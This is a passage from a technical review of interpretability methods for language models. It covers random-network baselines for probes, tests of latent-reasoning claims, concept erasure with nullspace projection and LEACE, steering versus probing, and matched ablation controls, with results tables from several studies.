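$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 20 random networks reaches the real score, $\hat p = 1/21$, or about 0.048. If one does, it rises to 0.095. They applied the test with 100 random networks to three probing tasks:

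| What the probe predicts | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, from BERT | Every layer does better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Part of speech, from BERT | Layers do better, most of all in the middle | Only middle layers do better |
| Latitude and longitude of place names, from Pythia-160M | All layers do much better | The last layers do better, by a smaller margin |

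For place names, the random networks kept the trained token vectors, and a probe on those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the final layer, while trained layers raised it slightly. Most of the geographic information a probe could read was therefore already in the token vectors.

The sentiment result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the trained model's advantage grew in later layers and a test that finds no difference may have missed a small one. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues call the comparison with random networks a low bar. They also want researchers to report how much an explanation varies with the data and the random seed, to say whether other explanations fit equally well, and to choose comparisons that suit the question. For example, reinitialising one block tests whether that block matters,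 and using a partly trained checkpoint tests whether the structure depends on the rest of training. Many of these comparisons take little compute because they require no retraining.

### Search and scratchpads in latent reasoning models

A fully random network is too crude a comparison for claims about a particular feature of how a model works. Latent reasoning models are an example. Most reasoning models write out their steps as text, but a latent reasoning model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as its next input several times before it answers. Researchers call these vectors latent thoughts and have looked for patterns in them, since nobody can read them as text.

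*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested two claims of this kind. The first concerns Coconut, a model trained in stages that replace more and more of the written reasoning with latent thoughts. Its developers concluded that it performs something like breadth-first search, keeping several paths open and gradually settling on the right one. The second concerns CODI, which learns to compress written reasoning into latent thoughts. Researchers concluded that it uses them as a scratchpad for intermediate results.

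The study trained versions of GPT-2 small separately on two tasks. Graph-hopping has 500 test questions that require following links to a target, and arithmetic has 1,319 school word problems. Two controls each changed one feature of Coconut:

- **Pause-as-thought** keeps the curriculum but removes the recurrence. Learned tokens fill the places of the latent thoughts, and nothing feeds back.
- **Mixed-stage Coconut** keeps the recurrence but perturbs the curriculum. At each training step, it has a 30% chance of practising a different stage from the scheduled one.

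The study also included GPT-2 without training on the tasks, and GPT-2 trained on written reasoning.

The researchers tested for search by stopping a model after a given number of thoughts and measuring the probability it gave to each node at the corresponding distance from the start. If the model searches, then with more thoughts its top choice should be right more often and its probability should concentrate on fewer nodes. The spread in the table is 1 if all candidates are equally likely and 0 if one has all the probability.

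| Model | Top choice right, 1 thought | Top choice right, 4 thoughts | Spread, 1 thought | Spread, 4 thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 65.1% | 92.9% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Pause-as-thought | 64.9% | 97.3% | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 90.7% | 70.9% | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The model without recurrence showed the pattern at least as clearly as Coconut. The model with recurrence and a perturbed curriculum became less accurate in its top choice as thoughts accumulated, but still answered 96.0% of the questions correctly. Recurrence is therefore neither needed for the pattern nor enough to produce it. The curriculum is a more likely source, because each stage trains the model to continue the written reasoning from where the latent thoughts leave off, which is close to what the measurement tests.

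For the scratchpad, the researchers converted the vector at each thought position directly into a token and checked whether it matched any intermediate result in the worked solution. The position columns give the percentage of problems with a match.

| Model | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | All seven positions | Accuracy on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 75.1 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 0.4 | 41.5 | 41.8% |
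| GPT-2 trained on written reasoning | 51.6 | 7.1 | 40.6 | 10.3 | 28.2 | 41.9% |
| Coconut | 29.4 | 73.0 | 19.7 | 71.6 | 45.4 | 35.7% |
| Pause-as-thought | 65.4 | 65.6 | 64.3 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 26.4% |
| GPT-2 without task training | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4% |

CODI's results are readable at every other position, but a similar alternation appeared in a model never trained with latent thoughts, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that CODI alternates between storing a number and working on it. Pause-as-thought had the most readable results and the lowest accuracy of the models trained on the task. GPT-2 without that training had almost no readable results, which suggests that the pattern comes from some part of training on worked solutions and not from the readout alone.

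Aswal and colleagues also argue that the results are not in order, because thoughts at later positions rarely match the steps with the same number. This argument is less convincing, because a scratchpad that recorded a result at every other position would fail that test even if it recorded the results in order.

In a replication with Llama-3.2-1B, the model without recurrence again reproduced the search pattern, and CODI's strict alternation disappeared. Llama without task training produced a matching result at 30.7% of positions, about the same as CODI's 30.2%, although it solved only 7.7% of the problems and CODI solved 44.6%.

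Finally, the researchers removed the latent thoughts from the GPT-2 models at test time:

| Model | Graph-hopping | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut showed its search pattern on graph-hopping, where it didn't need the thoughts at all, but it depended on them heavily for arithmetic. Mixed-stage Coconut did better on arithmetic without its thoughts, possibly because its curriculum kept it practicing written reasoning, which it could use instead.

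Removing the thoughts could mislead on its own, since the model may then reach the answer by another route. The researchers therefore patched activations from the original question into a run on a different one. On graph-hopping, restoring the thoughts recovered none of the original answer. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together recovered more than restoring the prompt did in Coconut, mixed-stage Coconut and CODI. The thoughts therefore contribute to the arithmetic answers, but the readable patterns were a poor guide to where they do so. The models were small and used only a handful of thoughts each, so larger ones may behave differently.

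### When a surviving signal is real

A signal that survives scrambling is not specific to the proposed mechanism, but it may still be real. Random networks preserve much of the structure of their inputs. Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for this. Suppose a token's vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of a few active concepts and $D$ assigns each concept a direction. A random layer that multiplies by $W$ gives

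$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which contains the same concepts with the same strengths, in new directions. An autoencoder that finds them has found something true about the text, even though training did not put it there. In small experiments, random networks with non-linear layers seemed to preserve this kind of structure too, and sometimes to strengthen it.

The part-of-speech probes are a similar case. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn that the layers that failed to beat random networks may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of this information is available from the words themselves and passes through random layers intact. An engineer can therefore read parts of speech from such a layer, but a researcher who claims that training built a grammatical analysis there needs evidence that the layer contains more than the words supply.

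A control can settle this if it removes only the information that context adds to the word itself. For example, "walk" is a noun in "a long walk" and a verb in "they walk home". A researcher could collect many such words and shuffle the labels only among occurrences of the same word, just as the study of written reasoning shuffled labels only within a position. If a probe does better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, it must be using information from the context.

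The researcher would then repeat the test on networks with random layers and the trained token vectors. This step is necessary because random attention heads also mix in neighbouring words, and an "a" shortly before "walk" already suggests a noun. If the trained network has the larger advantage, training has added information about how the word is used in its sentence. If the advantages are equal, the probe can still decode the information, but its result is not evidence that the trained layers produced it.

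## Whether a network uses what a probe can read

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so researchers need a separate test of whether the network uses it. The obvious test is to remove the information and see whether the network performs worse. This is hard to do well because the researcher has to remove all of the information and nothing else.

### Erasing a property from BERT

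Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked whether the language model BERT uses properties such as a word's part of speech when it predicts words. To erase a property they used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to strip information about gender from word vectors. The whole test, amnesic probing, goes as follows:

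1. The researcher trains a linear probe to predict the property from a layer's activations. For a property with two values, the probe comes down to one direction, a unit vector $w$.
2. The researcher removes each activation's component along that direction, replacing $h$ with $h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$. Now $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every input, so the probe has nothing to go on. (The vectors for which $w \cdot h = 0$ are the probe's nullspace.)
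3. The researcher trains a new probe on the altered activations. It can often find another direction that predicts the property.
4. The researcher removes that direction too, and continues until a new probe does no better than always guessing the commonest value.
5. The rest of the network runs on what remains, and the researcher measures how well it predicts words.

If the property has many values, each round removes one direction per value.

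Deleting hundreds of directions damages a model regardless of what they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. A second control addressed information that is merely correlated with the property, as a word's position in the sentence is with its grammatical role. They gave the true labels back to the model, retrained its output stage and checked whether its predictions recovered.

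The table shows results for BERT's last layer on ordinary text, where the model can see the word it has to predict and gets 94% right.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
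| Named entities | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The probe finds phrase boundaries quite well, yet removing information about them from BERT raised word accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, the same removal lowered accuracy by about one point. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the loss in word accuracy (0.09), although six is a small number to correlate. They suggest that BERT may already have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

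For parts of speech, the errors are more informative than the fall in accuracy. Before the erasure, BERT predicted a noun or a verb for 200 of 12,700 hidden determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. Afterwards it did so for 3,982 of them, for example predicting "rotate" in place of "and". We would expect such mistakes if the model had lost information about word classes, but not necessarily if the damage were general.

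The sizes of the effects are less reliable. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors leaves only 30, and the random control for grammatical relations did nearly as much damage as the erasure itself. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that removing random directions did more damage than removing the probe's directions, both for grammatical relations and for the 45 parts of speech. That evidence alone does not show that BERT uses either property.

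They then tried two erasers that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average activation for that class and the average for all the others. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) provably removes everything a linear probe could read. Both reduced probes to near guessing by removing 45 directions or fewer, and removing as many random directions now lowered performance by less than half a point. Erasing the 45 parts of speech lowered it by 29 points with mean projection and 23 with LEACE, compared with 82 in the original study. BERT therefore seems to use parts of speech, but most of the original drop came from removing other information along with them. Even the two better methods gave different results for grammatical relations, with a drop of 15 points for one and 7 for the other.

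All of these methods remove only what a linear probe can read. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on their word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still got 85% right. The later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear and might recover the information in the same way.

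### Deleting one direction leaves the variable in place

Many studies skip the repetition and delete the direction of a single probe. They then treat a large drop in performance as evidence that the network needs the variable and a small drop as evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) trains a new probe on the altered activations to check whether this deletion removes the variable.

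The main experiments used small four-layer networks of five designs, including transformers, older recurrent networks and Mamba, a newer design that keeps a running state as it reads. Each network learned to track either whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even (Parity), how three objects were arranged after repeated rearrangements, or how deeply the current bracket was nested. After the deletion, the fresh probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 networks. For instance, probes could read bracket depth perfectly from a transformer's first layer both before and after the deletion.

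Jiang explains this with an example in two coordinates. Suppose a variable $y$ is 0 or 1, and a layer stores it twice, so that $h = (y, y)$. A probe happens to use the first coordinate, so its direction is $w = (1, 0)$. Deleting that direction gives

$$h' = (y, y) - y\,(1, 0) = (0, y).$$

The old probe now reads 0 every time, but a new one reads $y$ from the second coordinate without error. What happens to the network depends on which copy the later layers use:

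| Copy that later layers read | Effect of the deletion | Usual inference |
|---|---|---|
| First | The network fails | The network needs $y$ |
| Second | No change | The network doesn't use $y$ |

Jiang rejects both inferences because $y$ was still in the layer each time, but the second seems worse. In the first case the network was using $y$, in the copy that the probe found, and a comparison with random directions can help rule out general damage. In the second case the inference is false. A large drop after deleting one direction is therefore some evidence that the network uses $y$, but a small drop is little evidence either way.

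The example also depends on how the researcher trained the probe. A probe with a penalty on large weights would give the two identical coordinates equal weight, and deleting its direction, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, would leave $(0,0)$ and erase $y$. The copies in real networks are less exact, since Jiang's probes had such a penalty and the variable still survived the deletion.

The penalty also matters because, as *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows, probes trained without one to predict a number can find directions that decode well but have no effect when a researcher intervenes on them. Sampling noise gives even an unused direction a slight statistical link to the variable, and a probe without a penalty can exploit that link. The paper recommends choosing the strength of the penalty by how well interventions along the resulting direction work. One of Jiang's results shows a related problem. In a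 larger, pretrained Mamba network, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction for Parity than along a random one. Deleting the probe's direction therefore removed hardly anything, and the resulting loss of 0.02% does not show whether the network used the variable.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

Jiang's corrected test returns to iterative nullspace projection and compares the erased subspace with random subspaces of the same dimension. It reports the relative loss,

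$$\frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}},$$

which is 0 if the network is unharmed and 1 if it falls to guessing. In a network that was right 98% of the time on a two-way choice, a relative loss of 0.71 would lower accuracy to about 64%.

For Parity and the rearrangement task, the average loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and design. With random subspaces, the loss was at most 0.04. In the main comparison, deleting a single direction had caused a loss of at most 0.05. However, an appendix gives 0.19 and 0.32 for two of the Parity networks, so the contrast may be smaller than the main comparison suggests.

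The test gave similar results in two pretrained language models that Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks. Both have 768 dimensions, and the procedure could remove up to 256 directions.

| Model and task | Fresh probe after erasure (chance) | Loss from erasure | Loss from random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Parity | 54% (50%) | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, Parity | 64% (50%) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
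| Pythia-160M, brackets | 42% (9%) | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 49% (9%) | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The erasure was usually incomplete. Fresh probes fell to chance accuracy in only 4 of 16 runs, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds. The losses also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity. The comparison is weaker on brackets, at least for Pythia, because removing a random third of the dimensions already did serious damage.

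The Parity results are also limited evidence because Jiang erased the answer itself, at or near the last layer. An output stage works much like a linear probe, so if no linear probe can read the answer from the final layer, the output stage will probably fail too. That makes the one exception, a small Mamba network, surprising. Removing 23 directions from its last layer brought a fresh probe down to 51.4%, yet the network solved the task as well as before. Perhaps the normalisation step before the output exposed the answer in a form that the probe had missed.

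The small bracket networks provide a more demanding test because the erasure took place in earlier layers. Removing 32 of 128 directions from the transformer's first layer worsened performance by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions. The three layers that followed could have recomputed the depth, but evidently they mostly did not.

### The most readable layer and the most damaging one

Researchers often intervene at the layer where a probe does best. In the pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on brackets, however, the largest effect came at a different layer. The table shows the loss from deleting the probe's single direction, with layers numbered from 0.

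| Model | Layer with the best probe | Loss there | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 19% | 7 | 30% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 4% | 9 | 21% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46% |

A probe's accuracy at a layer depends on what the network has written by then, whereas the damage from removing that information depends on how later layers use it. As an input moves through the network, information can accumulate while fewer layers remain to use it. A variable may even become readable as a by-product of the answer. For example, once BERT has selected "walks" as the missing word, a probe can detect that the word is a verb, although the model no longer needs that information.

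Elazar and colleagues found a similar pattern with full erasure. When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing information about the 12 parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and again at layer 12, though probes could read this information accurately only towards the end of the network. Jiang did not run the full erasure at every layer, so the losses in the table show where each model is sensitive to one particular deletion. Which layer is "best" is also partly arbitrary when several layers score almost equally. In one set of small Mamba networks, probes were perfect at two layers, but deleting the direction reduced performance by 12–14% at one and not at all at the other.

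Later layers can also restore what a researcher erases. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a faster recovery after using LEACE to erase a measure of a galaxy's spatial extent. The share of variation explained by a newly trained probe fell from 0.903 to about zero, but after the next attention block the measure was nearly as readable as before. The paper leaves open whether the network recomputed the same representation or formed a different one. Either way, a network that performs well after a perfect erasure at one layer may still be using the variable in later layers.

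### Readability and steering during training

A finished network can't reveal whether it learned to store a variable before it learned to use it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for the order in which these develop, using six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 143,000. Four families of tasks each contrasted possible answers under different conditions, such as the presence of a distracting cue. The study followed three measures, which it calls tracks:

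| Track | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal readability | How well a linear probe ranks positive above negative examples (0.5 is guessing) | At least 0.990 from step 1,000 at every size |
| Behavioural readability | The same score, calculated from the model's own output | Rose gradually, from 0.52 to 0.91 in the largest model |
| Causal efficacy | Change in the answer's score when the researcher adds the probe's direction to the activations | Within the range of random directions in 43 of 48 combinations of size and checkpoint |

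For the third track, Xun added $\lambda w$ to the activation $a$, where $w$ is the probe's unit-length direction and $\lambda$ sets the strength, and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length. Xun counted an effect as null if it was less than two standard deviations from the random average. Five of the 48 results fell outside that range, compared with about two expected by chance. Four of the five were negative, meaning that pushing towards the answer made it less likely, and all four occurred in the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000.

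Before collecting the data, Xun fixed two hypotheses and the rules for judging them. One concerned whether the onset of control shifts with model size, and the other whether control develops in a consistent direction over training. Both results were indeterminate. The slope for size was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 0.87. For training, three model sizes showed the same direction and three were undecided. A replication on two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, showed the same pattern more weakly. Xun concludes that probes become useful for monitoring a model long before their directions become useful for controlling it.

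The first track's score of 0.990 can't show that training had built a representation of the answer by step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint, because there is no untrained model for comparison. The work on control tasks and random networks showed that a probe can succeed on information that comes straight from the input. The third track's 43 nulls are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. No edit to any model had an effect above 0.016, while the typical effect of a random direction in the two largest models was about 0.03. Under the study's own rule, effects below this noise level are unresolved rather than absent.

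Another problem is that the edit's size was fixed. In the largest model, the typical size of the activations' component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. An edit of length 1 was therefore about 26 times the normal component at first and less than half of it at the end. Xun reports that stronger edits also had no effect in the null cases, which partly answers this objection. But Xun also divides the effect of the fixed edit by the growing component, and infers from the tiny ratio that the output uses the direction less and less. The ratio would shrink even if the output's use of the direction stayed the same.

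Xun does set a good example by verifying that each checkpoint's file differed from the others before using it. This check showed that a public copy of Pythia-2.8B contained identical weights under different step numbers. Undetected, the duplicates would have made a diagnostic look perfectly flat early in training.

### Adding a direction and erasing a subspace

Jiang finds that networks depend heavily on what probes can read, while Xun finds that shifting what probes can read almost never has an effect. The two interventions test different things, and the two-coordinate example shows how both results could come from one network. Suppose again that $h = (y, y)$, that the probe uses the first coordinate and that later layers read the second. Adding $\lambda$ to the first coordinate gives $(y + \lambda, y)$, and the output doesn't change however large $\lambda$ is. Erasing both coordinates gives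 $(0, 0)$ and leaves the network guessing, so the network does use $y$, though not from the coordinate the probe reads.

The networks also differed in what they could do. Jiang fine-tuned each model on its task, in most cases to high accuracy, so the models had an ability that an intervention could destroy. At step 1,000, Xun's larger models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on behavioural readability, which is close to guessing. If a model can't yet produce the answer, adding a direction that represents the answer is likely to have little effect.

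In a third study, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of edit to the same direction at the same layer. In layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the text-and-image models they studied, they took the direction that separates the average activation for text from the average for images. Removing each activation's component along this direction lowered accuracy on a text puzzle about coloured objects by 75.7 percentage points and raised accuracy on a logic puzzle by 2 points. Adding the direction, at strengths from 0.5 to 10, changed no result by more than 1.2 points. Part of this difference may arise because removal also deletes the component's constant part, as zero ablation does. Even so, an experiment that only added the direction would have suggested that it was unimportant.

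A search for the most readable direction would also have missed this one, even though it mattered. When Zhang and colleagues used it to tell two kinds of puzzle apart, it scored 54%, while random directions averaged 82.5%. The puzzles use such different vocabulary that almost any direction separates them.

### A readable variable without a selective edit

The opposite case comes from BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images. Images enter its language model by two paths, one for understanding pictures and one for producing them. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the model uses its visual training when it solves spatial puzzles given only in words. In one puzzle, the model reads a list of movements and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. They used logic puzzles as the control.

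Probes could read spatial information from activations near the end of the network. They could tell whether the movements ended ahead of the start or behind it 82.5% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. They could also tell whether the end point was far from the start or near it 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because every example came from the same puzzle, the probes could not succeed by recognising the type of task.

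The researchers then removed directions associated with each path and compared the damage to spatial and control tasks:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Halve the component along the generation path's text–image direction | Spatial tasks lost 16.8 points more than controls |
| Halve the component along the understanding path's direction | Spatial tasks lost 10.9 points less than controls, a difference that was not significant |
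| Remove 16 directions from the understanding path | Spatial tasks lost 19.7 points and controls 32.3 |

Zhang and colleagues removed between 1 and 32 directions from the understanding path, and the removal never harmed spatial tasks more than control tasks. When they amplified 16 of the understanding path's directions after damaging the generation path, spatial tasks regained 6.9 points and control tasks 5.1. They conclude that spatial information in the understanding path is entangled with the model's general abilities, so it can be decoded but not used to control spatial reasoning alone.

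That describes the edits accurately, but it does not establish that the model ignores the information. The directions the researchers removed came from differences between text and images, not from the probes that read the position, and they did not check whether the position was still readable after each edit. By Jiang's standard, nobody has yet tested whether BAGEL needs the position information. The generation path's direction is also not very specific, since the same edit lowered the score on a school mathematics benchmark by 53.6 points.

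In Emu3, one of the other models, a probe read the direction of the end point with 90% accuracy, but the model answered only 12–18% of the same puzzles correctly. Zhang and colleagues infer that Emu3 has the information and fails to use it. However, the probe did best on the embedding layer, before the network had done much computation, so it may have picked up a simple cue in the wording.

### What would settle the question for one variable

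*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites two requirements for an erasure test, completeness and selectivity. To test whether BERT uses part of speech to fill the gap in "They ___ home", for example, a researcher should remove all information about part of speech (completeness) and leave all other information intact (selectivity).

To check that the erasure is complete, the researcher trains fresh probes, including non-linear ones, at the erased layer and every later layer. If part of speech becomes readable again at a later layer, the researcher erases it there too. If the erasure is selective, erasing random subspaces of the same dimension should do much less damage, unrelated properties such as the topic of the sentence should remain readable, and restoring the part of speech should restore the predictions.

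The researcher can also replace the property instead of erasing it. If the activations for the missing word normally indicate a verb, the researcher swaps in values that indicate a noun and leaves the rest unchanged. A model that uses part of speech should now predict a noun. As with interchange interventions, such a specific error is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, but it is not conclusive, because the new values might act through a pathway that is dormant when the model runs normally.

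It is harder to show that a network doesn't use a property than to show that it does. If BERT's predictions stay the same after the erasure, the researcher still has to show that no trace of the property remained for later layers to read, and no known method guarantees this for non-linear traces. Jiang cites work in which an erasure that stopped one type of non-linear probe from reading the property didn't stop another. A researcher can therefore conclude from unchanged predictions, at most, that BERT doesn't need part of speech in any form that the chosen probes could detect.

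## Matched ablations

Removing part of a network usually hurts performance, so a drop in performance doesn't show that the part has a particular job. Any change of the same size might have caused the same drop. To test this, researchers use a matched control, in which they make the same change to similar components and compare the drops. The result depends on how they define "similar", and a better-matched control has overturned at least one published finding.

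### Zeroing the right numbers

In a worked example, Huang gave GPT-2 small four words, a full stop and the first three words again, as in "river chair stone apple. river chair stone", which the model should continue with "apple". Huang zeroed each of the 144 attention heads in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct word fell.

Even the zeroing can go wrong. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into one list of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix $W_O$, so its output is

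$$[z_1, z_2, \ldots, z_{12}]\,W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_O^{(h)},$$

where $z_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $W_O^{(h)}$ is the block of 64 rows that multiplies it. To remove the third head, a researcher has to set $z_3$ to zero before the multiplication. An existing program that Huang audited zeroed the third block of 64 numbers after it. All 12 heads contribute to those numbers, so the program removed a slice of every head and left most of the third head in place.

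The program ran without errors and produced a plausible ranking of heads. But the effects it measured correlated at only 0.057 with those of the correct ablation, and the two rankings had none of their top five heads in common. Huang now runs automatic tests to confirm that the code zeroes exactly the intended numbers and that undoing the change restores the original output.

### Floors and ceilings

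GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying examples right but none of the examples in a second task, adding two numbers. Accuracy on addition therefore can't fall, whatever the researcher removes. When accuracy is close to 100%, a model can become much less confident and still give the right answer.

For this reason Huang measured the logarithm of the right answer's probability, which can rise or fall on both tasks. The unit is the nat, and a drop of 0.412 nats multiplies a probability by $e^{-0.412} \approx 0.66$. On the copying task the right word typically had a probability of about 44%. That drop would reduce it to about 29%, and the word could still be the model's top choice.

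A floor effect can also make an ablation look more informative than it is. *CircuitLens* (2026) zeroed 46 heads in a model and in two further-trained versions of it. On a school mathematics benchmark, the original model's accuracy fell from 81.20% to 0.23%, and the trained versions lost 84.2 and 86.0 points. This erased the advantage gained from training, as would any ablation that left every model scoring near zero. The result therefore shows that the heads are critical to the task, but not that they carry what the extra training added.

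### Selecting and testing on different data

The heads with the largest measured effects will look important on the data used to select them, even if they aren't. Suppose none of the 144 heads mattered and their measured effects differed only by chance. The five largest effects would still average about 2.2 standard errors above zero, while the expected average for the same heads on fresh data would be zero.

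Statisticians call choosing a question and answering it with the same data "double dipping", and *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces concern about it to the 1940s. The usual remedy is to split the data. In simulations of randomised experiments, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that splitting brought the bias close to zero but left a smaller sample. The bias was worst when samples were small and noisy and the candidates were nearly tied, and slight when one candidate was clearly ahead.

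Huang selected five heads on 100 copying examples and tested them on 100 others. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves (a rank correlation of 0.974), so selecting and testing on the same examples would have done little harm here. A researcher who has too little data to set half aside can run the experiment twice, swapping the halves. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this for a direction associated with responses it calls derails. The directions from the two halves were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.82).

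### A thousand random sets

Huang compared the five selected heads with 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model and with 1,000 layer-matched sets. Like the selected set, each layer-matched set had three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11, but it contained none of the selected heads.

| Heads | Average loss per head, in nats | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The five selected | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% interval) |
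| Random sets from any layer | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of sets) |
| Layer-matched sets | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of sets) |

As in the earlier comparison with random networks, the Monte Carlo p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. Here $k$ is the number of the $B$ control sets that do at least as much damage as the candidate set. For each type of control, no set did as much damage as the five heads, so $p = 1/1001$, or about 0.001.

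Huang averaged effects already measured for single heads, so the thousand draws required no extra computing. This also limits the test to five separate ablations, and removing all five heads together could do more or less damage than the separate effects suggest.

The comparison shows that these heads matter more than others for copying, but they might matter for every task. Huang therefore subtracted their effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, which implies that removing a head worsened addition by about 0.273 nats, two-thirds as much as it worsened copying. Only 5% of random sets had a difference above 0.163, and the p-value was 0.078. In a preplanned rerun with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. The heads of a smaller model, DistilGPT2, did pass this test ($p = 0.001$).

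Addition was a poor comparison task because GPT-2 small can't add. The loss on addition therefore measures a change in how the model guesses numbers, not damage to an ability. A task the model does well would have given a clearer answer. Still, four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and every later layer builds on their output, so it would not be surprising if removing them hurt performance on many tasks.

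### What a control should match

Matching the number of heads and their layers is enough for some questions. Other interventions need more:

| Property to match | How a mismatch can mislead |
|---|---|
| Number of components | Removing more parts usually does more harm |
| Layer | Damage to an early layer can spread through all the later ones |
| Norm (the length of the vector removed) | A larger change disturbs later layers more, whatever it contains |
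| Dimension | Each extra dimension removed can take more information with it |
| Variance removed | Activations barely vary along most random directions, so removing one changes little |
| Number and depth of sites | Ablating at several layers, or close to the point of measurement, gives the network less chance to recover |

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) ablates features found by a sparse autoencoder and uses a control set matched by norm. It computes the norm of the vector that the chosen features add to the residual stream, then adds other features to the control set in random order until their combined contribution has about the same norm. *DV-Lens* (2026) edits columns of weight matrices and draws its control columns at random from those of similar norm. It rescales each control edit to the size of the real one and discards any pair that differs by more than 2.5%.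 The real edits succeeded 30.82% of the time and the controls 3.13%.

The result of a matched ablation can depend on which norm is matched. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) ablated a head in layer 26 of Gemma 4 31B. This did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with similar activation norms, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads whose output matrices had similar norms.

### Equal dimension, unequal damage

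Researchers check an erasure by comparing it with the removal of random subspaces of equal dimension, which is a weaker comparison than it appears. In a model with $d$ dimensions, removing a random direction removes on average only $1/d$ of an activation's squared length, or about 0.02% if $d$ is 5,120. Removing a direction that the network uses will often remove far more.

In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned directions accounted for between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance in activations, while random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges the same mismatch in its control, so its experiment can't separate the effect of removing a particular subspace from that of removing any subspace the model heavily uses.

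*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) shows how comparing an ablation with random ones can inflate a result. For 17 concepts in 29 models, Henry found the direction that separates texts expressing a concept from texts that don't. Ablating that direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The median ratio between the two reductions was about 2,550, but Henry doesn't treat it as the size of the effect, because doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio. The concept's direction also beat all ten random directions in every pair of concept and model tested, which is sounder evidence.

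Even a weak control can reproduce much of the damage caused by a targeted ablation. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchy in language models. They trained probes to predict the distance between two steps of a model's reasoning in the structure of its argument, then erased the subspace that the probes used. They tested each model on school mathematics problems that it had solved before the erasure.

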